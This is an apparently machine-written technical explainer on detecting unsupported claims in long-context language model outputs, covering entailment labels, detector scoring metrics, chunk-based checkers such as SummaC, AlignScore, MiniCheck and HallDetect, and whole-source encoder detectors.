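# Detecting hallucination in long-context language model outputs with entailment models and synthetic benchmarks

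## What it means for an output to be unsupported by a long source

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes more of it. People often give one a document, such as a contract or a book chapter, and ask for a summary or an answer to a question. Sometimes the output contains statements that the document does not support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations and have built hallucination detectors to find them. Many detectors rely on an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one piece of text follows from another. Others use a second language model, called a judge model, to assess whether the document supports the output. The document is the *source*, and a *claim* is a short statement taken from the output to be checked on its own.

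Long sources make this harder. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. BERT, the small language model on which many entailment classifiers build, has a window of 512 tokens. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) uses book chapters that average 5,101 tokens and summaries that average 505. An average summary nearly fills BERT's window, and an average chapter would need ten windows, so many detectors cut the source into chunks. General-purpose language models can take in the whole chapter but may not make good use of everything in it, and a family of tests measures how well they do.

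### Faithful to the source, true of the world

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (mainly agreement with what the user supplied). Hallucination here means unfaithfulness to the source, that is, content the source does not support, whether or not it is true.

An unsupported claim is either *contradicted* by the source or *unmentioned* in it. In an example of contradiction from Huang and colleagues, the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region of central Africa according to the source, but in "mountain ranges" according to the summary. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an unmentioned claim, in which a passage describes the casualties at the Battle of Gettysburg as the war's highest but gives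 no number, and the answer puts them at over 50,000. The passage neither supports nor contradicts that figure.

Most papers use "intrinsic" for claims the source contradicts and "extrinsic" for claims it doesn't mention, but usage varies. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a claim intrinsic if it garbles material from the source. One example is a summary that says "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", written from an article in which Khan is only a candidate. The article does not rule out that Khan once held the office, so on a strict reading the claim is unmentioned. The proportions of intrinsic and extrinsic claims reported in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

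A source can support a false claim and fail to support a true one. Chen and colleagues told the annotators of their benchmark, TRIVIA+, to mark a plainly wrong claim as supported if the article supports it. Annotators were also told to mark an answer as unmentioned if it gives Pete Docter's job title at Pixar and the article mentions Docter but not the title.

A claim that the source does not support may still be true. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, some written by four summarisation systems and some by BBC journalists. Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists'. The journalists had added things they knew that were not in the article, but more than 90% of the systems' additions were false. More recent annotation (below) suggests that the balance between true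 and false additions has shifted a good deal since those 2020 models.

### Entailment and its three labels

Entailment, also called natural language inference, is a relation between a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. The relation has a direction. For example, "two dogs are running" entails "animals are running", but not the reverse.

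Much of the labels' present working meaning comes from a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers a photo's caption without the photo and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The table gives the example from their instructions and the verdict each label yields when the premise is a source and the hypothesis is a claim.

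| Label | Hypothesis for "Two dogs are running through a field." | Verdict on a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Supported |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Unmentioned |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradicted |

One argument for reading "supported" as "entailed" is that a faithful output should add nothing to its source, and a claim that follows from the source adds nothing. Liu and colleagues describe a line of detection work in which a response counts as faithful only when the context entails it. This definition also lets detectors use existing classifiers and training data.

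There is some evidence that entailment works as a test of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness. An entailment classifier reached a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stayed below 0.2. A correlation of 0.43 is only moderate, and training the classifier on pairs of single sentences before applying it to whole articles probably lowered it. They also point out that a summariser can always pass an entailment test by copying out the first sentence of the article, so a high score is evidence only of faithfulness.

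People disagree about these labels even when the text is short. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements per pair, with premises averaging 14 tokens. At least three annotators agreed on 98% of pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. The lower agreement on neutral matters because detectors need that label for claims the source doesn't mention.

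"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this ambiguity by tying each pair of sentences to one photo. But a long source may describe a dozen similar events, and the checker has to work out which one the claim is about.

### Where the fit is loose

A claim about a conversation can seem supported without being entailed. Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, give a chat in which Greg has to work late and argues with Betsy over who will fetch Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Most readers would guess the same, but nobody in the chat confirms it. Ramprasad et al. call this a circumstantial inference. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by two large language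 models, GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, against 1% for BART, an older and smaller system. Whether such a guess counts as an error depends on the setting, which an entailment label does not take into account. Guessing at a family tie is mostly harmless, but guessing from talk of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is not.

Summaries also generalise. The guidelines of Chen and colleagues accept the claim that a company "handles fulfillment logistics" when the article describes it picking, packing and shipping products. That seems right, and it is still entailment in the everyday sense, but no sentence in the article matches the claim. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) separates such cases from those with explicit support, where every event and relation has an equivalent in the document. Annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries and found that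 61% had explicit support, while another 13% followed from the document only implicitly. A false generalisation can look much the same. In one of the paper's examples, golfers equalled a record by making five holes-in-one in a day, but the summary states that one player tied the record with two. In a long source, the passages that a checker must combine to tell a sound generalisation from a faulty one may be many pages apart.

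The hardest cases are true facts that the source leaves out. In another example from Ding and colleagues, an article reports that Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can tell that the summary is right. Ding and colleagues define this category formally, using *D* for the document, *E* for knowledge of the world and *s* for the sentence. The sentence is "Out-Dependent" if *D* alone does not entail *s* but *D* and *E* together do. It is fabricated if neither *D* alone nor the two together entail *s*, and *D* does not contradict it.

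About 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent, 12% were fabricated and roughly 3% were contradicted, so more than a third of the sentences that the documents did not support were true. The comparison with 2020 is rough because the texts and annotation rules differ, but true additions are no longer rare. Ding and colleagues count 6% of GPT-5's sentences as unfaithful and place another 16% in their uncertain classes, nearly all of them Out-Dependent. Requiring support from the document alone could put GPT-5's rate above 20% with the same annotations.

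Using an entailment model does not settle how much outside knowledge to allow. The 2015 crowd workers wrote their captions using the premise "and what you know about the world", so the training data depends on an unspecified amount of outside knowledge. Chen and colleagues tried to specify the amount by letting their annotators look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or persons.

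### Scoring a detector

Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs contain a hallucination, and that a detector flags 32 of the 100. A confusion matrix sorts the outcomes.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (20) | 16 true positives (TP) | 4 false negatives (FN) |
| Clean (80) | 16 false positives (FP) | 64 true negatives (TN) |

The usual scores all come from these four numbers:

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct: TP/(TP + FP) = 16/32 = 0.50.
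- *Recall* is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector catches: TP/(TP + FN) = 16/20 = 0.80.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 32/52 = 0.62.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of clean outputs that the detector passes, TN/(TN + FP) = 64/80. Here both are 0.80, so the average is 0.80. Chance is 0.5.
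- The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)), which comes to 0.51. It runs from −1 to 1, and a coin toss scores 0 on average.

Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue against F1 in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, stressing that its formula omits true negatives. As a result, F1 depends heavily on the proportion of hallucinated outputs in the test set. For a detector with recall and specificity of 0.80, increasing the number of hallucinated outputs from 20 to 50 in a test set of 100 raises F1 from 0.62 to 0.80. MCC also rises, from 0.51 to 0.60, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.80.

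F1 also rewards a detector that does no work. Let *p* be the share of hallucinated outputs among *n*, and flag all of them. Then TP = *pn*, FP = (1 − *p*)*n* and FN = 0, so

F1 = 2*pn* / (2*pn* + (1 − *p*)*n*) = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.67, which is higher than the 0.62 of the working detector in the table. No other strategy that uses no information has a higher expected score. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) considers a classifier that gives all *n* cases the same score and so can choose only how many to flag. If it flags *c* cases, its expected F1 is 2*pc*/(*pn* + *c*), which increases with *c*, so the best policy is to flag everything.

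A detector that flags everything does poorly on the other two scores. Its recall is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Its MCC is 0/0, which Chicco and Jurman set to 0 by putting a tiny number in the empty cells and letting it shrink toward 0.

An F1 score should therefore be reported with its floor, the score a detector would get by flagging everything. In the test set of Liu and colleagues, 52% of the summaries are hallucinated, so the floor is 0.68. In TRIVIA+ the hallucinated share is 35%, so the floor is 0.52. An F1 of 0.65 would be well above the floor on TRIVIA+ but below it on the test set of Liu and colleagues.

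### Two meanings of "synthetic"

Test-makers use "synthetic" for two different things. One is a *planted error*, which tests a detector. Liu and colleagues took human experts' summaries of book chapters and had GPT-4o alter about half of them, either by adding a made-up sentence or by rewriting a sentence so that it contradicted the original. They could then label each summary without reading the chapter. A *natural error* is one that a model makes while trying to do its task, and somebody has to find it.

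A *synthetic task* tests a long-context model. In the best-known design, the test-maker hides a fact (the needle) in a long stretch of other text (the haystack) and asks the model a question about it. Harder versions add distractors, which resemble the needle but do not answer the question.

Both are less realistic but provide a known answer, though with planted errors that answer is less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues note that a model told to hallucinate may not do so, and that the supposedly clean texts may contain natural errors if a model wrote them. They also argue that planted errors differ from natural ones in ways that make them easier to detect.

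Checking a claim against a long source is itself a long-context task, which is partly why BAMBOO, a multi-task benchmark of long-context ability, includes hallucination detection. To confirm a claim, the checker has to find the relevant passage, as in a needle-in-a-haystack test, but to establish that the source never mentions it, the checker has to rule out support anywhere in the text.

On TRIVIA+, detectors do worse as sources get longer. Chen and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.74 for six detectors on sources under 1,000 characters, and 0.50 to 0.62 on sources over 5,000. Some of that fall is probably an artefact of F1, which drops when hallucinated answers are rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same. Hallucinated answers make up 40% of the short cases but only 28% of the long ones. For a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 at both lengths, that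 difference alone would lower F1 from 0.71 to 0.62, which is almost exactly the drop for the plain judge model. A fine-tuned detector fell from 0.73 to 0.50, which is more than the difference can explain.

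## Checking claims against pieces of the source

Most detectors built on an entailment model split the output into sentences or claims and the source into chunks. They run the model on every pairing of a chunk with a sentence or claim, then combine the scores into one verdict. They differ mainly in chunk size, how the model is trained, and how the scores are combined.

### Why detectors cut the source up

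One reason to check claims against pieces of the source is that BERT and similar encoders have a 512-token window, which the premise and hypothesis have to share. Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) warn in *AlignScore* that a detector built on such a model can silently drop text that does not fit. A claim that rests on the dropped text then looks unsupported.

*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) measures the loss from checking against only part of the source. On 2,000 summarisation cases, an entailment model limited to 800 characters of source reached an AUC of 0.567. (AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated output as more suspect than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.) Running the same model over chunks of the full source took about twenty times as many model calls and raised the AUC to 0.633 using the minimum of the scores, or 0.683 using their mean.

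Splitting the source into pieces can help detect unsupported claims even when the whole source fits in the model's input. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. An entailment model given both full texts assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment. When it compared one pair of sentences at a time, it gave the last summary sentence a probability of at most 0.04 against every document sentence. Laban and colleagues attribute the high score to a mismatch with the model's training data, which consists mostly of single sentences.

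They then varied how they split the articles and summaries in six datasets of news summaries. For each piece of a summary, they took the highest score it received against any piece of the article, then averaged these scores. The table gives balanced accuracy for two entailment models, one trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and the other on MNLI plus VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset.

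| Article cut into | Summary cut into | MNLI | MNLI + VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left whole | Left whole | 0.564 | 0.721 |
| Left whole | Sentences | 0.574 | 0.731 |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 0.652 | 0.726 |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 0.703 | 0.721 |
| Sentences | Left whole | 0.587 | 0.684 |

Laban and colleagues recommend splitting both texts into sentences. This works well for the MNLI model, but the VitaminC model did just as well with neither text split, and its best setting left the article whole. The mismatch therefore seems to depend on the particular training data, and not simply on premise length, since the evidence passages in VitaminC average only 25 words. On short news articles, a well-chosen training set can provide much of the benefit of chunking, but it can't help with text that falls outside the model's input window.

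### From sentence pairs to larger chunks

SummaC, the detector that came out of this work, starts from a matrix. Let *E*ᵢⱼ be the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, for a summary of *N* sentences. The simpler version of the detector finds the strongest support for each summary sentence and averages:

score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

In the example above, the three maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without its last sentence, it would score 0.985.

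The maximum depends on a single score, and Laban and colleagues found it sensitive to outliers. Their second version sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns the 50 counts into one score. Balanced accuracy on the six datasets rose from 0.721 to 0.744. However, the layer was trained on news articles, and the counts grow with the length of the source. A document ten times as long as those articles has roughly ten times as many scores in the lowest bin, and the layer was not trained on counts that large.

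Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, object to the sentence pairs themselves. If the first, third and sixth sentences of a source support a claim only when read together, each will score low alone. Their detector, SCALE, uses chunks of 512 tokens. It asks Flan-T5, a general text-to-text model, whether a chunk *c*ᵢ implies an output sentence *g*, and converts the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" into a probability. The sentence gets the highest probability that any chunk gives it:

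SCALE(*g*) = maxᵢ *P*(*c*ᵢ entails *g*)

Memory is the only limit on the size of a chunk, so the 512-token window of BERT does not apply here.

To test SCALE, Lattimer and colleagues had annotators check summary sentences against 52 television scripts averaging 6,073 tokens. SCALE reached an AUC of 0.761, while SummaC's trained version reached 0.509, barely better than chance. Some of that gap may come from the change of entailment model, but SCALE's performance also rose as the chunks grew, up to about 1,000 tokens, with the model held fixed. SCALE was about six times faster than QAFactEval, a detector that generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source, but its lead in AUC is less secure. QAFactEval scored 0.735, and Lattimer and colleagues report only 58 inconsistent sentences, so chance could account for the difference.

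AlignScore, from the same year, cuts the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, which leaves room in the window for the sentence under test. Its formula has the same shape as SummaC's, with chunks *o*ᵢ in place of source sentences and *l*ⱼ for the sentences of the output:

AlignScore = meanⱼ maxᵢ alignment(*o*ᵢ, *l*ⱼ)

Most of the novelty is in the model that computes "alignment". Zha and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering, fact verification and summarisation. On the SummaC datasets, the larger version averaged an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.810 for SummaC's trained version. With the same model, splitting the source into chunks worked better than splitting it into single sentences or not splitting it at all.

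Zha and colleagues also retrained the model, leaving out one task at a time. Dropping question answering hurt performance the most. Dropping the entailment datasets improved results on most of the benchmarks, and they suspect that the short premises and hypotheses in those datasets are part of the reason. It is a little odd that a detector of this kind does better without entailment data, but the result fits the earlier finding that sentence-level training transfers badly.

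### Training a small checker to combine sentences

Larger chunks give the model more evidence, but the model still has to connect it. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) created training data to teach this. They took a claim from Wikipedia, broke it into separate facts, and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then worked all the sentences into a document. One claim is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were in the Tijuana Stadium, "a structure with a capacity of 3,000". In a document generated for this claim, one sentence mentions that the stadium used to hold 1,500 and another that renovations doubled its capacity, but the figure 3,000 never appears. Leaving out either sentence produces a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim.

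A second method starts from real news articles and deletes sentences one at a time. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples, and Tang and colleagues added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset. Three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand and found that about a fifth of the automatic labels were wrong.

The resulting checker, MiniCheck, gives a yes-or-no answer and does not distinguish contradicted from unmentioned claims. It reads long documents in chunks, of about 500 words in the best version, and accepts a claim if at least one document supports it. On ten human-labelled datasets, that version averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.747, close to GPT-4's 0.753 and ahead of AlignScore's 0.704. Running it on the whole test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Without the 14,000 synthetic training examples it scored 0.599, so training on planted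 evidence can evidently help a checker detect natural errors.

The average document length in these datasets ranges from about 100 to 1,900 words. Tang and colleagues note that none of the datasets requires a checker to combine widely separated evidence. The training taught the checker to combine sentences within one chunk. Later sections report how AlignScore and MiniCheck score on longer sources.

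### Whether to break sentences into claims

A sentence can be partly supported. According to one summary sentence in *MiniCheck*, some airlines say both the weather and labour problems are out of their control, but experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims, two about what airlines argue and two about what experts dispute. In the source, an interview, the expert accepts the weather as an excuse but rejects labour problems. So only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported.

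Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting such sentences into claims before checking them, although earlier work had found that it helped. They counted a sentence as supported only if all of its claims passed. With splitting, average balanced accuracy rose by 0.003 for GPT-4 and 0.011 for AlignScore, but fell by 0.014 for MiniCheck and 0.033 for the trained version of SummaC. A sentence typically splits into two to four claims, and the computation needed increases in proportion.

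Requiring every claim to pass may explain some of the losses. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject 19% of sentences that contain four supported claims. Splitting a sentence into claims still shows a reader which part failed, and a detector that first has to search for evidence may need separate claims as queries.

### HallDetect

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, combine most of these ideas in a detector from August 2026 called HallDetect. A small language model first copies out the claims in the output, up to ten of them. The detector then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal groups of sentences, which makes at most 31 overlapping chunks. An entailment model called DeBERTa-v3-large scores each claim against all of them.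 The score of a claim *c* is its best entailment minus its best contradiction, and the two may come from different chunks *k*:

Score(*c*) = maxₖ *P*(entailment | *k*, *c*) − maxₖ *P*(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

A geometric mean over the *n* claims gives the hallucination score for the output:

FED = 1 − (Score(*c*₁) × … × Score(*c*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

If any claim scores zero or less, FED is 1. HallDetect flags the output when FED is at least 0.5.

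In the paper's worked example, a news story reports that a mayor praised a light-rail extension and a council member voted against it, but the summary claims that the mayor opposed the extension. In the paper's illustrative figures, the claim's highest entailment score is 0.18 and its highest contradiction score is 0.86, so the claim scores −0.68 and the whole summary fails. Oukelmoun and colleagues think one contradicted claim should be enough to fail an output, whereas Zha and colleagues chose a mean for AlignScore so that one bad sentence would not dominate.

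This scheme works less well for claims the source never mentions. If every chunk is neutral on a claim, its highest entailment and contradiction scores are both small, and the verdict can depend on which is larger. For example, an output might contain nine claims that score 0.9 and a tenth that the source never mentions. If the tenth scores −0.01, FED is 1 and HallDetect flags the output, but if it scores +0.01, FED is 0.43 and the output passes.

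The main test set is QAGS-CNN/DM, a set of human-labelled summaries of news articles of 700 to 800 words. The table gives F1 on all four test sets, with the range of scores across three language models used to extract the claims. The baseline runs the same entailment model once on the whole source and the whole output.

| Test set | HallDetect | One pass over everything |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news) | 0.734–0.771 | 0.638 |
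| TofuEval (dialogue) | 0.333–0.362 | 0.286 |
| FalseSum (planted errors) | 0.678–0.731 | 0.465 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical) | 0.455–0.672 | 0.429 |

Much of HallDetect's lead on news articles comes from flagging more summaries. Its recall there is 0.96 to 1.00 and its precision 0.58 to 0.64, while the single pass has a recall of 0.52 and a precision of 0.83. The paper doesn't give the share of summaries that are hallucinated, but it can't be much above 54%, because one rival method caught 98% of them at a precision of 0.527. If the share is half, flagging every summary would give an F1 of 0.67, and balanced accuracy would be 0.64 to 0.71 for HallDetect and 0.71 for the single pass. A lower share would favour HallDetect. On TofuEval, the best run has a precision of 0.224, so more than three in four flags are false alarms.

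Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say the design is for auditing, where missing a hallucination is worse than raising a false alarm. The baseline differs from HallDetect both in how it splits the output and in how it chunks the source, so we can't tell from the results which of the two helped. They also didn't compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, a comparison they call the most important next experiment.

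### The arithmetic of length

As a source grows, a maximum over its chunks can only go up. Suppose an entailment model wrongly finds support for a hallucinated claim in 1% of chunks, and that its errors are independent. With *N* chunks, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99^*N*

Suppose a checker accepts a claim if any chunk of the source appears to support it, and the entailment model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly accepting an unsupported claim on each chunk. The chance of at least one false match is then 2% for a news article in two chunks, 10% for a 5,000-token book chapter in ten chunks, and 87% for a 100,000-token source in 200 chunks. To keep that chance at 5% with 200 chunks, the model could wrongly accept only about one chunk in 3,900.

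The 87% figure is only illustrative, because real errors are not independent. If a model's errors tend to fall on the same claims, fewer claims will have a false match. But a hallucinated claim often involves people and places that recur throughout the source, and the error rate on chunks that mention them may be well above 1%. In either case, a longer source gives more chances for a false match, so a threshold that suits news articles will be too lenient for books.

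One remedy is to require more than one good match. *VeriTrail* (2025), which runs several detectors on whole books, replaces AlignScore's maximum with the mean of the *k* best chunk scores and tries values of *k* from 1 to 15. With *k* = 5, a claim with one false match at 0.95 and four other chunks at 0.02 averages 0.21 and fails. But a true claim that the source supports in only one place gets the same score.

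HallDetect's subtraction of the contradiction score guards against false matches only if some chunk contradicts the claim. It also adds a risk, because the highest contradiction score, like the highest support score, can only rise as the source gets longer. When a long source describes similar events, such as two sinkings in different oceans, a passage about one can seem to contradict a true claim about another. If that contradiction is as strong as the support, the whole output fails.

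Long outputs are also a problem because HallDetect's geometric mean dilutes the effect of a single low-scoring claim. Two claims at 0.9 and one at 0.05 give a FED of 0.66, and the output is flagged. With four claims at 0.9, the same low-scoring claim gives 0.495, just under the threshold. With nine it gives 0.33, and with twenty it would give 0.22. HallDetect's default cap of ten claims prevents the last case but leaves the remaining claims unchecked. The book-chapter summaries of Liu and colleagues average 505 tokens and probably contain more than ten claims.

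Plain averages have the same weakness. In a twenty-sentence summary with nineteen sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the SummaC formula gives 0.93. That score is reasonable as a measure of how much of the summary is supported, but much less useful for finding out whether anything in it is wrong.

HallDetect limits the number of comparisons by using at most 31 chunks, so the chunks must grow with the source. For a 100,000-token source, even the smallest chunks are about 6,000 tokens long. The paper's settings enable truncation but don't specify a token limit. Microsoft's recipe for fine-tuning the same base model on MNLI truncates inputs at 256 tokens, but HallDetect uses a version fine-tuned on more datasets, and its limit may differ.

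If the limit is 512 tokens, the encoder would process only the opening of each piece. The coarser divisions would add almost nothing, because each of their pieces starts where one of the sixteen smallest pieces starts and would be truncated to the same opening. HallDetect would therefore process only about 8,000 of the 100,000 tokens. With a much higher limit, the encoder would have to process premises thousands of tokens long, which chunking is supposed to avoid. Neither problem matters much for a 750-word article, because its smallest pieces are only about 50 words long.

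### Support that no single chunk contains

If the two sentences about the Tijuana Stadium were fifty pages apart, one chunk would contain the fact that the renovations doubled the capacity and another the fact that the stadium used to hold 1,500, but neither would entail a capacity of 3,000. Every method that scores chunks separately and keeps the best score will reject the claim, however good its entailment model is. Overlapping chunks help when the evidence straddles a chunk boundary, but not when it is further apart than the length of a chunk. Using chunks of several sizes can cover wider gaps, but the largest chunk must still fit in the encoder.

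Retrieval is another way to bring distant passages together. *VeriTrail* describes INFUSE, a method that ranks the source's sentences by whether they entail the claim or the claim entails them. It adds the top-ranked sentences to a set one by one and stops when the model's probability of "neutral" starts to rise. It then scores the claim against the whole set, so two distant sentences can support it jointly, but only if both rank highly. A sentence saying that a renovation doubled the capacity could be missed, because it neither entails the claim that the capacity is 3,000 nor follows from it.

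Some systems retrieve evidence but still don't combine it. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) retrieves five sentences for each claim and uses an entailment model to score each one separately. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match, five comparisons produce at least one only about 5% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because retrieval selects the sentences most similar to the claim, and false matches are most likely among those.

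Finding the right passage is hard. Lattimer and colleagues had SCALE search the television scripts by repeatedly cutting the text in two and keeping the half that better supported the sentence being checked. This takes far fewer model calls than scoring every line. In 47% of cases, the best version found a line that annotators had marked as relevant, compared with 34% and 41% for two other methods.

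Pronouns cause a similar problem at much shorter distances. "He voted against the proposal" supports a claim about David Hsu only if the chunk also shows who "he" is. Oukelmoun and colleagues name this as the main bottleneck in HallDetect, where separating pronouns from the names they refer to produces false contradictions.

The usual fix is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, with names in place of pronouns. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this on seven datasets, and it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims. Average balanced accuracy didn't improve for any of the eight checkers they tried. GPT-4's stayed the same and MiniCheck's fell by 0.006. They suggest that models guess the meaning well enough from context, but they still expect rewriting to matter when a detector has to search for its evidence. Rewriting the claims also leaves the pronouns in the source unchanged. A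 detector would have to rewrite the source chunks too, which for a book means generating a lot of text that could contain new errors.

Claims that something never happens are the hardest case. An ordinary claim needs only one supporting chunk, so taking the maximum score across chunks works well, but "the detective never returns to the village" depends on every chunk, because a single return makes it false. Unless the source states the point outright, each chunk is at best neutral, and the maximum stays low even if the claim is true. HallDetect's highest contradiction score would catch a false version, but a true one scores near zero, just like a claim the source doesn't mention. Claims about "the only witness" or "the first time" have the same problem.

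Retrieval doesn't help here because there is no passage to retrieve. Larger chunks don't help either, unless one holds the entire source. A detector has to base one judgement on information from all the chunks, either by learning to combine them, as Liu and colleagues' model does, or by giving a judge model the full text.

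## Checking an output against the whole source

A detector can base a single judgement on the whole source by reducing each chunk to a vector (a list of numbers) and training a small network to compare all the vectors at once. Other detectors use an encoder with a context window long enough to hold both the source and the output, or give both texts to a judge model.

### One vector per chunk

Liu and colleagues cut both the source and the output into chunks of fixed length. Their detector then works in four steps:

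1. A pretrained encoder reads each chunk by itself and turns it into one vector.
2. The detector lines up the vectors, source first and output second, with a separator between them and an extra summary vector at the front.
3. An attention layer updates each vector with a weighted mix of all the others, so the summary vector can draw on every chunk.
4. A classifier uses the summary vector to decide whether the output contains a hallucination.

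The best setting found uses 32 source chunks and 8 output chunks of 256 tokens each, so the source can be up to 8,192 tokens long. The encoder is RoBERTa-large, and training adjusts both the encoder and the attention layer.

An ordinary encoder compares every token with every other, so the work for *n* tokens grows as *n*². Liu and colleagues give the cost of their design as *k*², where *k* is the number of chunks. That counts only the comparisons between chunk vectors. The encoder also makes *c*² comparisons within each chunk of *c* tokens. For 40 chunks of 256 tokens, the comparisons in one layer come to:

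- without chunks, *n*² = 10,240² ≈ 105 million
- with chunks, *kc*² + *k*² = 40 × 256² + 40² ≈ 2.6 million + 1,600

Encoding the chunks takes almost all the computation, so doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the computation needed. To check 20 claims against 32 chunks, a piecewise detector would run its entailment model 640 times, while this design runs its encoder 40 times. Because the encoder processes the source separately from the output, a system could store the source's vectors and reuse them for later outputs about the same document.

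The drawback is a loss of detail, because the encoder has to reduce 256 tokens to 1,024 numbers without access to the claim being tested. In an entailment model, the claim's tokens attend directly to the source's tokens, so the model can compare a wrong date with the right one. Here, that comparison is possible only if the compression preserves both dates.

Natural errors are often short. Half of the 13,277 hallucinated spans in RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection of about 18,000 model-written answers and summaries, are five tokens or shorter, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026). The errors that Liu and colleagues planted each take up a whole sentence, so they probably change a vector more than a short error would. Their model beat a prompted GPT-4o-mini on those planted errors, but it may not keep that lead on errors as small as a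 wrong digit.

The verdict also covers the whole output, so it doesn't show which part of a 500-token summary is wrong. The model needs training data from the domain where it will be used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest planting errors in documents from each new domain. They report checking about 19 summaries a second, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini, but the first figure comes from eight GPUs and the second from a commercial service, so the ratio is a poor guide to cost.

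### Labelling the output token by token

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) fine-tunes ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT with a window of 8,192 tokens. The model takes the source, question and answer as one sequence and gives each answer token a probability of being hallucinated. Consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.5 form a span. In one RAGTruth example, the third quartile is correctly described in the source passage as separating the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the answer has "highest 75%". The human annotators marked only those two words, and a token labeller can in principle do the same.

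On RAGTruth, the larger LettuceDetect model reached an F1 of 0.792 at identifying hallucinated answers, compared with 0.634 for a prompted GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the hallucinated answers, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Its F1 was not far above the score from flagging every answer, which would be at most 0.57. This limit follows from the results for a prompted GPT-3.5, which caught 92% of the hallucinated answers at a precision of 0.37, so at most 40% of the test set can be hallucinated. At locating the hallucinated spans, LettuceDetect's F1 was 0.589 and GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.283.

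None of this tests long sources, because the longest RAGTruth example has 2,632 tokens. Newer detectors have wider windows, but on RAGTruth their scores have barely moved:

| Detector | Window in tokens | F1, whole answers | F1, spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large (February 2025) | 4,096 | 0.792 | 0.589 |
| *Fast and Faithful* encoder (March 2026) | 32K | 0.770 | – |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base (July 2026) | 8,192 | – | 0.528 |
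| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B (July 2026) | 32,768 | 0.818 | 0.574 |

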